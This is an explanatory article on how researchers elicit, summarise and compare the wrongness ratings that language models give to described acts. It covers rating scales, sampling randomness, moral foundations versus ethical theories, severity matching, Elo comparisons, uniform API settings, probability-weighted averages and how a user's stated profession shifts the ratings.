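# Measuring and comparing moral judgement scores across language models

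## What moral ratings are and how they are summarised

In research on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), a moral rating is a number that a model gives when asked how wrong an act is. Researchers average many of these ratings, measure how much they vary, and use the results to describe one model as stricter than another. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) define a moral judgement broadly, as the evaluation of a behaviour or situation against a set of norms or principles. They add that models only mimic such judgements by generating text. A rating is therefore evidence about a model's output, and showing that the model holds anything like a conviction would take much more evidence.

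### One scenario, one number

A scenario is a short description of something a person does. Here is an invented one:

> Marta's brother skipped a shift to go to a football match, and a colleague had to cover for him. He asks Marta to tell his employer that he was ill. She rings the employer and says he was ill.

The researcher places the scenario in a prompt, which is the text that the model receives, and adds a question:

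> How wrong is what Marta did? Answer with one whole number from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (as wrong as an act can be). Give only the number.

If the model answers 60, that number is a wrongness rating, and a higher rating always means that the model judges the act to be worse. Published studies use other scales. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models to rate behaviour from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong". Some scales run in the opposite direction. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a scale from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable. Comparing those ratings with wrongness ratings requires reversing them first, so that a 7 becomes a 1, because otherwise a harsh model will look lenient.

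### Why the same prompt can bring a different number

The same model may answer 65 when given the same prompt in a fresh conversation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a process called sampling, the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "60" has a probability of 50 per cent, "65" of 30 per cent and "70" of 20 per cent, about half of all answers will be 60, and a researcher who asks only once could get any of the three.

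Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the answer should never change, but in practice it sometimes does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines that the developer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, attributes this mostly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the results of the arithmetic vary very slightly with batch size. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is picked.

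A repeat is one of several answers that a model gives to the same prompt. How much repeats differ depends a lot on what the researcher asks for. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked 19 model configurations questions about healthcare cases, ten times per condition, on five-point or seven-point scales. The median configuration gave its own most common answer 63 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Chance alone would give 20 per cent on a five-point scale and 14 per cent on a seven-point scale. The models were therefore far from random, but on some questions more than a third of a typical model's answers differed from its most common one, even with so few points to choose from.

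Verdicts change less than ratings when a model is asked the same question again. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) ran ten configurations three times on each of 100 scenarios. The two-way verdict changed on 0 to 7 scenarios per configuration, while the ethical theory that the model named as the basis of its answer changed on 4 to 22. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.043 and 0.055 on a measure where 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even split. These studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but a gap is to be expected because a rating can move without changing the verdict. For example, a model whose rating of Marta drifts from 60 to 70 has called the act wrong both times.

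A single answer is a poor basis for scoring a model's ratings. Kirgis averaged ten separate queries for most models. For the few whose providers reveal answer probabilities, Kirgis took a weighted average of the three most likely answers instead of repeating the query.

### Moral foundations and ethical theories

The phrase "moral framework" has two meanings in this literature, and a score means something different under each.

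Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, describes the types of concern, called foundations, behind people's quick moral reactions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Researchers use the foundations to group scenarios. In Kirgis's scenarios, for example, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway (care), a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness), and an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). The rating prompt does not mention the foundations. The model rates each act, and the researcher averages the ratings within each group.

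Ethical theories come from philosophy, and each is a general account of what makes an act right or wrong. Here the researcher keeps the scenario fixed and changes the instruction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, put every scenario to a model under five theories in turn. Each prompt told the model to reason strictly within one theory and to leave the considerations of the others aside. The five theories, with what each would bring to Marta's phone call, are:

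- Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good, on the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism*. The lie keeps her brother out of trouble, and against that a utilitarian sets the cost to the employer and the colleague.
- Deontology is a family of theories about which choices are required, forbidden or permitted, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts with judging acts by their consequences. A rule against lying can condemn the call even if nobody ends up worse off.
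- Virtue ethics starts from moral character, where the other two start from consequences or rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains. The question becomes what an honest and loyal person would have done.
- Care ethics gives weight to relationships and to meeting the needs of people who depend on us, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits it mainly to Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s. That he is her brother matters here in a way that it does not for a utilitarian.
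- Contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's version, counts an act as wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, to shorten the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The colleague who worked the extra shift has fairly obvious grounds to reject a principle that lets people lie their way out of work.

The instruction does change answers. Lee and colleagues asked the model yes-or-no questions about two versions of each scenario, rather than asking for ratings. The five theories produced the same pair of answers in 256 of the 657 scenarios. In the other 401, about 61 per cent, at least one theory produced a different pair. The scenarios were drawn from deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, so this share would presumably be lower for acts that nearly everyone condemns.

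If a model's average rating is higher for care than for loyalty, the model may weigh care more heavily, or the care scenarios may describe worse behaviour, since the two groups contain different acts. Comparing ratings across ethical theories rules out the second explanation, because the model rates the same act under each theory. However, these ratings show how the model applies a theory it was told to use, and they may differ from the ratings it would give without that instruction.

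The two kinds of framework also do not map onto each other. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, used both to classify the reasons that models gave. A refusal to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley could count as both obedience to a rule and concern about suffering. Neuman and colleagues treat any link between foundations and theories as a rough guide, so it would be a mistake to read a high fairness average as a sign of deontology. Readers often have to work out for themselves which kind of framework a study used. Of the 45 datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed, the creators of nine relied on a theory without explaining it even minimally, and the creators of eight more specified no theoretical basis.

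### What the average, the spread and the range tell a reader

Say that an invented model rates Marta's call under each theory as follows.

| Theory the model was told to apply | Wrongness rating |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35 |
| Care | 40 |
| Virtue | 60 |
| Contractualist | 65 |
| Deontological | 80 |

The average score of 56 is the general level of a model's ratings over a stated set of scenarios and frameworks. It depends on that set, since the same model would average much higher on a set of murders and much lower on a set of white lies.

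The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. To interpret it, the reader needs to know what varied. A small spread over repeats is good because the model gives much the same number each time. A small spread over scenarios may mean that the ratings barely separate minor wrongs from serious ones, as when a model rates both Marta's lie and an armed robbery at about 60.

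The framework range is the highest framework average minus the lowest. With a single scenario, each framework average is one rating, so the range here is 80 minus 35, or 45 points. A model that rated the scenario 56 under all five theories would have the same average but a range of zero. Because the range depends only on the highest and lowest values, it would stay at 45 if the other three ratings changed but remained between 35 and 80.

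Averages can also show a pattern that appears in none of the individual answers. A model that answers 20 half the time and 100 the other half has an average of 60, which it never gave as an answer. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, using six sets of scenarios and presenting each in two orders. Averaged over all twelve versions, four of the five models appeared to have a clear and very similar ranking of moral concerns, with one kind of care violation as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. That ranking mostly disappeared within the separate versions. Reversing the order of presentation alone changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. The finding does not apply directly to ratings, because the models were choosing between pairs, whereas a set of ratings can always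 be put in order. It is still a good reason to look at the separate ratings before trusting their average.

None of the three numbers is enough on its own to call a model harsh. An average of 56 is high if other models average 45 on the same scenarios, but low if they average 70. There is also no correct value to compare it with; Neuman and colleagues note that moral dilemmas have no equivalent of the percentage of correct answers on an ordinary test. Calling a model "harsh" or "lenient" therefore always requires a named comparison group that rated the same acts. Even then, one word may not be enough. Kirgis found that, compared with a sample of American adults, models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong, so "harsh" would be accurate for only half of these moral foundations.

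### Two things called a "moral score"

A wrongness rating is a model's assessment of somebody's act. Other researchers use "moral score" for an assessment of the model itself, in which a person or a second model grades its answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), for example, reports overall scores of 89 for GPT-5's answers and 74 for people's answers, on criteria drawn from three ethical theories. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because both often run from 0 to 100, but a moral score of 89 means that the answers were judged good, while a wrongness rating of 89 means that the model judged an act to be very wrong.

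The "total moral score" in *MoralBench* (2024) grades a model by its agreement with human opinion. If people rate a statement 2.73 out of 5 on average, a model earns 2.73 points for agreeing with it and 2.27 for disagreeing. The total is the sum of these points over all the statements.

The most elaborate grading scheme of this kind is *MoReBench* (2025), for which experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. To check whether the grade depended on the verdict, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. The two sets of texts scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. A model could therefore reason equally well whether it rated Marta 20 or 80. The average score, the spread and the framework range describe only the ratings, not the quality of the reasoning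 behind them.

### Why anyone compares the ratings

People already ask language models moral questions, and Clausen and colleagues point to research suggesting that a model's advice can influence what users decide. Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as fields where organisations are deploying models as decision aids. If one model treats small lies as serious and another treats them as minor, the advice a person gets could depend on which model they use.

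Companies also use models to moderate online posts, and researchers use them as graders. *MoReBench* used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to decide whether each piece of reasoning met each criterion, partly because the best-performing grader cost about 80 times as much. A strict moderator removes more posts and a strict grader gives lower marks, so it would be useful to know in advance which models are strict. It is an open question whether wrongness ratings can predict this, because giving a number on request is a different task from deleting a post.

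## Choosing the scenarios, frameworks and rating scale

### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

A researcher who wants ratings sorted by moral foundation can start from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 scenarios for studies of people, published in *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015). Each one briefly describes somebody breaching one foundation. One of the authority vignettes reads, "You see a woman spray painting graffiti across the steps of the local courthouse."

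The vignettes are similar in sentence structure and complexity and avoid references to particular social groups, as *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* explains. They also leave out openly political content, so that raters are less likely to judge an act by their politics. The set comes with norms, which are reference ratings collected from people. Members of a national online panel rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale, with about 30 raters per vignette. The courthouse graffiti vignette averaged 3.3.

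The controls on the vignettes are incomplete. One sanctity vignette identifies its character as homosexual, and some of the loyalty vignettes assume an American reader. For a Polish sample, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* replaced a US ambassador who jokes in Great Britain about stupid Americans with a Polish ambassador in Germany. A language model has no home country, so if it gives the original a low rating, it may put little weight on loyalty, or it may have no reason to treat America as its own side.

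The vignettes have also been public for more than a decade, so they are probably in models' training data. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) note that with any published scenario, a model may be repeating an answer from its training data. Writing new scenarios avoids this problem, but they then need norming. Switching to another existing dataset may add less variety than it seems to, since Clausen and colleagues traced most of the datasets in their survey back to three, all built mainly on Reddit posts and crowdsourced answers.

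Questionnaires about abstract principles do not produce wrongness ratings, because they do not describe a specific act to rate. The 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, asks how far a person agrees with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Someone can agree with that and still see little wrong with a morgue worker eating his pizza off a corpse (a real vignette, rated 3.2).

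Nunes and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models are "moral hypocrites", and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding as a gap between the models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements. Wasson and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the values a model reports do not predict its later judgements. The study tested older models, and the gap may be larger or smaller in current ones, but the result is enough reason not to use questionnaire answers as a substitute for ratings of acts.

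### Matching the severity of the acts

A model may give higher average ratings for care than for loyalty only because the care scenarios describe worse acts. This could happen with the vignettes. Wasson and colleagues list 42 of them with their human ratings, in six blocks from most to least severe, and the physical-care vignette is rated higher than the loyalty vignette in every block. The averages over the six blocks are 3.15 for physical care and 2.10 for loyalty. A model that copied the human ratings exactly would therefore have a framework range of more than one point on a five-point scale, entirely because of the choice of acts.

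The remedy is to pick acts that people rate about equally. The same list contains enough for a small example:

| Foundation | Act | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Care (physical) | A teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep | 2.7 |
| Sanctity | A man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink | 2.6 |
| Fairness | A soccer player pretends that an opponent has seriously fouled him | 2.5 |
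| Loyalty | A former US general says he would never buy an American product | 2.5 |
| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders | 2.5 |
| Liberty | A man tells his girlfriend that she must convert to his religion | 2.5 |

These ratings range only from 2.5 to 2.7. With about 30 raters per vignette, a difference that small could easily be noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, each average has a standard error of about 0.18. A real study would need several acts per foundation, and matching gets harder as the number grows. Only two of the six loyalty vignettes on the list reach 2.5, while every physical-care vignette does. The matched set therefore contains the gravest disloyalty and the mildest cruelty, neither of which is typical of its foundation.

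Matching also makes the test depend on the panel's opinion. On a matched set, a framework range above zero means that the model gives different scores to acts that these raters considered about equally wrong. Raters in another country might have produced a different matched set.

The choice of acts can reverse a result. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare people who had each done one act, then ranked the five foundations from 1 (morally best) to 5 by how the models judged the acts in each. Authority's average rank was 1.3 over all 229 acts but 4.6 over a subset of 20, although the models and their choices were the same. The subset's worst authority act, a member of the clergy sexually abusing minors for years, is much more serious than its worst care act, somebody throwing a cat across a room.

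An unmatched set is less of a problem when the aim is only to compare models. If one model has a range of 40 points and another 10 on identical acts, the acts cannot explain the difference, though they could explain why both ranges are above zero.

Sorting acts by foundation introduces some error, because one act can breach several foundations at once. When three people independently sorted the 229 acts, their majority choice matched the original label for 198 (86 per cent).

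### Applying every theory to every scenario

Ethical theories need no matching, because the model rates the same act under each one, but its ratings may depend entirely on the instruction to apply a theory. Suppose two models rate Marta's phone call at 30 and 60 when the prompt mentions no theory, and both rate it at 80 when told to reason as deontologists. The 80s show that the models have a similar idea of what a deontologist would say about lying, but not which model is harsher. Averaging over theories would therefore understate a real gap of 30 points. A large framework range is similarly ambiguous, because a model that exaggerates the contrast between theories will have one regardless of how it rates acts when no theory is mentioned.

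Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, treat this as a separate ability, which they call steerability: how flexibly a model's moral outlook can change in response to a prompt. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 13 tested it, each in its own way. The simplest safeguard is to include a version of the prompt that names no theory and to report its ratings separately. With five theories, that means six prompts per scenario instead of five. The ratings without a theory are then the evidence about harshness, and the others describe how the model responds to instructions. (How accurately it applies each theory is a further question.)

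### Choosing the scale

The formats in use differ in what they can record.

| Format | A neutral act | An extremely wrong act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this wrong?" | No | Yes | A white lie and a robbery can get the same answer |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 4 | Only five possible answers |
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 100 | Most of the numbers have no agreed meaning |
| −4 to 4, from very bad to very good | 0 | −4 | Only half the scale is for wrong acts |

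A yes-or-no question measures a model's threshold for calling an act wrong. Over many scenarios, the share of acts the model calls wrong is a usable measure of harshness, but this share cannot distinguish a model that would rate all those acts at 55 from one that would rate them all at 95.

Each number on the scale from 0 to 4 can have a label, and the five points suit comparison with the human norms. But the scale is coarse enough that a model may have to give a 3 to two acts it would rate slightly differently on a finer scale, and small differences appear only after averaging over many acts. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, although a model that always answers in multiples of ten is using an 11-point scale.

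Scales that run from bad to good need care when converted to wrongness ratings. On the scale from −4 to 4, changing the sign turns a −3 into a wrongness rating of 3, equivalent to 75 out of 100, and gives good acts negative ratings. On a scale that starts at "not at all wrong", drinking a glass of juice and rescuing a stranger both get 0. Losing that distinction doesn't matter if the test is about wrong acts, but if the set includes good acts, the two kinds of scale will give different averages.

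The same number can also mean different things on two scales. In *The Bitter Truth about Morality*, people marked a line from "extremely morally bad" to "extremely morally good", and the marks became scores from 0 to 100. A neutral act belongs near 50 on that line, but near 0 on a scale that measures only wrongness. Reversing the scores would leave neutral acts with a wrongness of 50. To align the two scales, a researcher would double the distance below 50, so that a score of 20 becomes a wrongness of 60.

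Converting ratings to a common scale only makes their ranges match. A model that answers 3 out of 4 would not necessarily answer 75 if asked for a number out of 100, so every model in a comparison should get the same format.

Examples in the prompt can give the numbers a shared meaning. To label how good or bad their 229 acts were, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a scale from −2 to +2 with an example for each point: poisoning a neighbour's dog (−2), punching a friend in an argument (−1), drinking orange juice in the gym (0), returning a lost wallet (+1) and entering a burning building to save a stranger (+2). They also instructed the model to keep a minor wrong at −1 even if it was the worst act in the batch. The labels matched the median of three human annotators for 207 of the acts. In a study of harshness, though, examples could remove some of the differences the study is meant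 to measure, because they show each model how severe certain acts are supposed to be.

### Grave, mild and neutral acts

A scale with a top produces a ceiling effect, in which very grave acts collect at the highest number and differences between models disappear. Here are two invented models:

| Act | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking orange juice in the gym | 0 | 0 |
| Pretending that an opponent committed a foul | 30 | 50 |
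| Marta's lie to the employer | 40 | 60 |
| Armed robbery | 95 | 100 |
| Torturing a prisoner | 100 | 100 |

Model B is 20 points harsher on the two mild wrongs, but its average for the robbery and the torture is only 2.5 points higher because its scores can't go much above that on this scale. A researcher who tested only grave crimes would conclude that the models barely differ. The spread across scenarios would also shrink, since every model would give nearly the same score to each one.

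Mild wrongs are therefore the most informative acts in the set. Neutral acts show little about harshness, because most models should rate them at or near zero, but they are a useful check. If a model gives the orange juice a 15, either it rates a harmless act as wrong or its scale starts at 15, and in both cases its other ratings should be checked. Research on people has long included neutral acts. *The Bitter Truth about Morality* used a student choosing a major and a waiter interacting with co-workers, and *‘It’s not just immoral!’* included two unobjectionable behaviours among its 61.

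A few very serious acts are worth keeping to check that a model uses the top of the scale. It is best to set the balance between these and milder acts in advance, using human norms or a pilot with models outside the comparison, because removing acts after seeing the results would let the researcher decide which model looks harsh.

### Why pairwise choices cannot reveal harshness

Some researchers ask which of two people or two acts is morally better instead of using a rating scale. This avoids ceiling effects, and nobody has to agree on what a 60 means. But these comparisons don't measure how harsh a model is. If model B rates every act 20 points higher than model A does, the two will make the same choice in every pair.

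The Moral Composition Arena, the test that Zhang and colleagues built around their 229 acts, shows this in the arithmetic. The acts run from sexual abuse to rescuing strangers from a burning car, and each describes one person. A model sees two of these people at a time and must say which is morally better. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every act starts at 1000. Before each comparison, a formula gives act A's expected score against act B:

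expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

An act's actual score is 1 if it wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. A's rating then changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores. If two acts are both rated 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. If an act rated 1100 is compared with one rated 1000, the higher-rated act has an expected score of 0.64, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses.

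In each Elo comparison, one act gains the points the other loses, so the average over all 229 acts stays at 1000 for every model, however severe or forgiving the model is. The published averages confirm this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 1005 for care, 995 for fairness, 1000 for loyalty, 1028 for authority and 967 for sanctity. Weighted by the number of acts in each foundation, these average 1000, as do Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Elo ratings can therefore show how a model judges acts relative to each other, but not how severe it is overall.

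The researchers built the Arena to test whether a model's judgement of a person follows from its judgements of the person's separate acts. They made 160 profiles of two acts each and had the models compare those as well, for a total of 29,134 choices. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73 per cent of the variation in the profile ratings. The remaining variation was partly systematic. Profiles with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong were rated 35 points above profiles with two minor virtues, even though the separate acts added up to almost the same total. An example is someone who pulls a stranger and an infant from a burning car but once had drinks with a colleague during work hours without telling the boss. The difference was positive in all ten models. On five comparisons of this type, 25 human participants sided with the models in 62 per cent of their choices, which is not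 reliably different from an even split.

A model's average score over separate acts predicts a good deal about how it would judge a person with a mixed record, but it would miss the extra weight the model gives to the extreme act. The researchers used one wording and did not collect graded ratings, so it is unknown whether this extra weight would also appear on a scale from 0 to 100.

Another limitation of Elo is that it assigns a number to every act, so it always produces a ranking, even if the choices contradict one another. For example, a model might call A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which no ranking can fit. Wasson and colleagues tested directly whether choices were transitive, meaning free of such circles.

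The researchers tested five models at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices, each covering every pairing of seven kinds of violation. They recorded the probability that the model would pick each option, rather than collecting its answers. In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. When every choice had to have a probability of at least 90 per cent, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers also checked whether a model might be switching between several consistent rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order of presentation and the second least bad in the other.

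All five models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might make their choices more orderly. The comparisons were also hard, because the acts were of roughly similar severity. Many pairs in the Arena compared a hero with a criminal, which probably partly explains why its results look so much more orderly.

A study can use ratings to measure how harshly a model judges each act, and choices to test whether those ratings are meaningful. If a model rates faking a foul at 30 and Marta's lie at 60, it should pick the lie as the worse act whichever is presented first. A researcher could run this check on a few dozen pairs.

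### Do tidy scenarios make the task too easy?

All the scenarios so far state the morally relevant facts in a sentence or two. Snoswell and colleagues object that this does "99% of the work on behalf of the model". In life, morally relevant details are mixed with many irrelevant ones, and noticing the relevant ones is a large part of judging well. By their count, only one of the 69 papers in their survey gave models a raw stream of information to search. McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint about research on people in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*. They argued that short texts lack the cues of everyday interactions, and collected 69 videos of moral behaviour as an alternative.

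Kilov and colleagues tested the objection with six models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published vignettes, and nearly 600 people judged whose answers were better. Four models did better than the humans at identifying what was morally relevant, and none did worse. The other experiment used 12 new scenarios, with less morally loaded language and the relevant details buried among irrelevant ones. Three models did worse than the humans, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a result equivalent to winning about 41 per cent of its comparisons with a human answer.

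The reversal supports the objection, but it has several possible causes. The new scenarios were unpublished as well as untidy, so the models may have lost the advantage of having seen the scenarios before. There were only 12 new scenarios, and the human answers were ones the researchers had picked as the best of several. The models tested are also much less capable than those of 2026.

The same experiment, however, gives a reason to keep scenarios short in a study of harshness. On the untidy scenarios, the models were no worse than people at giving reasons for the features they had identified or at drawing an overall conclusion, but they had trouble noticing the features in the first place. If Marta's lie sits in the middle of three pages about football and dinner plans, a rating of 10 could mean that the model is lenient or that it missed the lie. The model is much less likely to miss the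 lie in a two-sentence scenario.

Ratings of tidy scenarios can still be valid, but they only measure how a model judges an act that somebody has already picked out. A model reading a long email thread has to find the act itself. A researcher interested in that use could write a short and a long version of each scenario, have the model rate the act in both, and ask it after the long one to list what was morally relevant. If the model rates a lie as less wrong in the long version and leaves it off the list, it probably overlooked the lie. If it lists the lie but still rates it as less wrong, the surrounding detail has made the model more lenient.

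## Collecting ratings under the same conditions for every model

A difference between two models' ratings is evidence about the models only if the researcher asked both in the same way. This takes some care, because providers offer different settings, and an unsupported setting may have no effect and produce no warning.

### The procedure

1. Choose an exact version of each model, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, and record it. A general product name may refer to a different version next month, and the ratings may shift with it.
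2. Send every model the same text. Use the API, the interface through which a program queries a model, because a chat app may add hidden instructions or details it has stored about the user.
3. Set the temperature and the reasoning setting, and record what the provider actually applied.
4. Ask about each scenario in a fresh conversation.
5. Take repeats in rounds, going through all the scenarios once before starting again. If a provider changes something halfway through, the change then affects all the scenarios about equally.
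6. Save every reply in full, including refusals and replies without a number.

Temperature is the setting most likely to go wrong unnoticed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but two of the OpenAI models accepted only their default of 1.0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) requested 0 on every call. OpenAI's own API returns an error when its reasoning models get this request, but the study used a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. The gateway accepted the request without an error, and those models ran at their default.

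This matters because temperature affects the average as well as the spread. The model in the earlier example answers 60, 65 or 70 with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If those are its probabilities at a temperature of 1, its average over many repeats will be 63.5. At temperature 0 it will answer 60 almost every time, so the same model will look 3.5 points more lenient. A temperature of 1 is probably the easiest setting to use for every model, since some models accept no other value.

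Reasoning, the intermediate text that some models produce before answering, is harder to match across models. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) lists the reasoning controls of six providers, which range from several levels of effort to an on-off switch, and one provider offers no control. Two of the interfaces changed during the study. After one of these changes, a request that used only Google's old setting got the default level of reasoning instead of an error. The study's software therefore recorded every setting it had to drop in the results file, a practice worth copying.

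Even models from the same company sometimes cannot be tested under identical conditions. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked four Claude models to rate a whistleblower's motives. Three answered without reasoning, but users cannot turn reasoning off in Opus 5.5, so Wu and Shi ran that model at low effort.

Presenting each scenario in a fresh conversation stops earlier scenarios from influencing later answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some choices changed when the researchers shuffled the cases or removed the models' memory of earlier ones, although shuffling made no clear difference to the models' overall priorities. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, and Kirgis both asked one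 question per prompt to avoid this influence.

### Two ways to get one number per scenario

The simplest method is to average the repeats. If a model answers 60, 65, 60, 70 and 60, its rating for the scenario is 63.

The other method uses the probabilities from which the software draws each answer. Some providers return the most likely tokens along with their probabilities, so a single call can replace many repeats. The researcher multiplies each point on the scale by its probability, adds up the products, and divides by the total probability of all the points:

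rating = Σ (point × probability) / Σ probability

The division, or rescaling, is necessary because some of the probability usually belongs to tokens that are not ratings, such as the first word of a refusal. Here is an example on a scale from 0 to 4, using only the three most likely tokens:

| Scale point | Probability | Point × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
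| Total | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The rating is 2.50 without rescaling and 2.78 after dividing by 0.9. Skipping the rescaling is equivalent to counting the missing tenth as an answer of 0, which makes the model look more lenient than it is.

Rescaling the top three probabilities is exact only if the missing 0.1 of probability belongs to tokens that are not ratings. If it belongs to the rating 1, the true average is 2.60, and 2.78 is too high, so it is better to collect the probabilities of all five ratings before rescaling.

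The formula that Kirgis printed multiplies each of the top three rating tokens by its probability and adds the products, but doesn't divide by the three tokens' total probability. Kirgis used this method only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models. If the actual calculation also skipped the division, these models would look slightly too lenient compared with the rest. The error may be negligible, since it is only about 1 per cent of the rating when the top three tokens hold 99 per cent of the probability, but it would be larger for acts on which a model's answers vary a lot.

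Rescaling can also hide that a model was unlikely to answer with a rating. If the rating digits hold only 2 per cent of the probability, the formula still produces a normal-looking rating. To guard against this when reading probabilities from the model Gemma 4 12B, Wu and Shi excluded any rating where the digits' total probability was below 20 per cent. For one version of their scenario, the model produced no digit at all.

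Costa and colleagues compared the two methods. They had models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing various characters. OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so they gave any missing digit the lowest probability on the list, which made almost no difference. For the smaller models, they also ran 50 repeats at each of three temperatures, and the results agreed well with those calculated from the probabilities.

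Repeats are still the better choice for most comparisons because they work with every model. *Wrong and More Confident* quotes Microsoft's documentation, which lists token probabilities among the features that reasoning models do not support. A list of 20 tokens also cannot cover all 101 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers should use the same method for every model, whichever they choose.

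### What the user's profession does to the ratings

A prompt can affect ratings without containing any moral argument. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) tested whether a model's ratings depend on who appears to be asking. They used two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both at temperature 1.

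Each conversation had six messages. The first four established the user's profession through neutral talk about work, naming the profession only once and mentioning none of the acts under test. The fifth asked for an immediate rating of one act from 0 to 100. The sixth asked the model what it thought the user's role was, and whether that role had influenced the rating. The twenty professions ranged from judge and physician to debt collector and casino pit boss. The ten acts, which included killing, deceiving, cheating and breaking the law, came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's rules of common morality. Repeating each combination of profession and act 30 times produced 6,000 conversations per model and 12,000 in total.

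The profession affected the ratings of every act in both models. The table shows some of the gaps between the professions with the highest and lowest average ratings.

| Model | Act | Gap between professions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Depriving someone of pleasure | 36.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Breaking the law | 36.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Breaking the law | 21.7 points |

Each of these gaps is between the highest and lowest of twenty averages, so two professions picked at random would usually differ by much less. The effect was still large enough to change how GPT-4.1 mini ranked the acts. When the user was a judge, a debt collector or a pit boss, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

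Gemini's ratings of killing averaged 99.5 and varied only slightly across professions, because the ceiling effect again left little room for them to differ.

The study has no neutral condition. In pilot tests, the models attributed some profession to the user even after a generic opening, so Fourie and colleagues could not measure how far each profession moved the ratings from a baseline. Larger models might also react less to the user's profession. A simple remedy for anyone comparing models is to leave the user out of the prompt and make sure that no stored profile or earlier message describes the user.

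One difference between the two models persisted whatever the asker's profession. Gemini rated depriving someone of pleasure as more wrong than GPT-4.1 mini did. This consistent gap is much better evidence of Gemini's harshness on this act than a gap found with a single prompt.

### Refusals and hedged answers

In 44 of the 12,000 conversations the model hedged, answering in prose instead of giving only a number, and in 58 it refused to give a usable rating. Fourie and colleagues read the hedged replies and recovered a clear rating from 36 of them. These ratings were systematically lower than the number-only answers for the same model, profession and act, so dropping hedged answers makes a model look harsher than it is.

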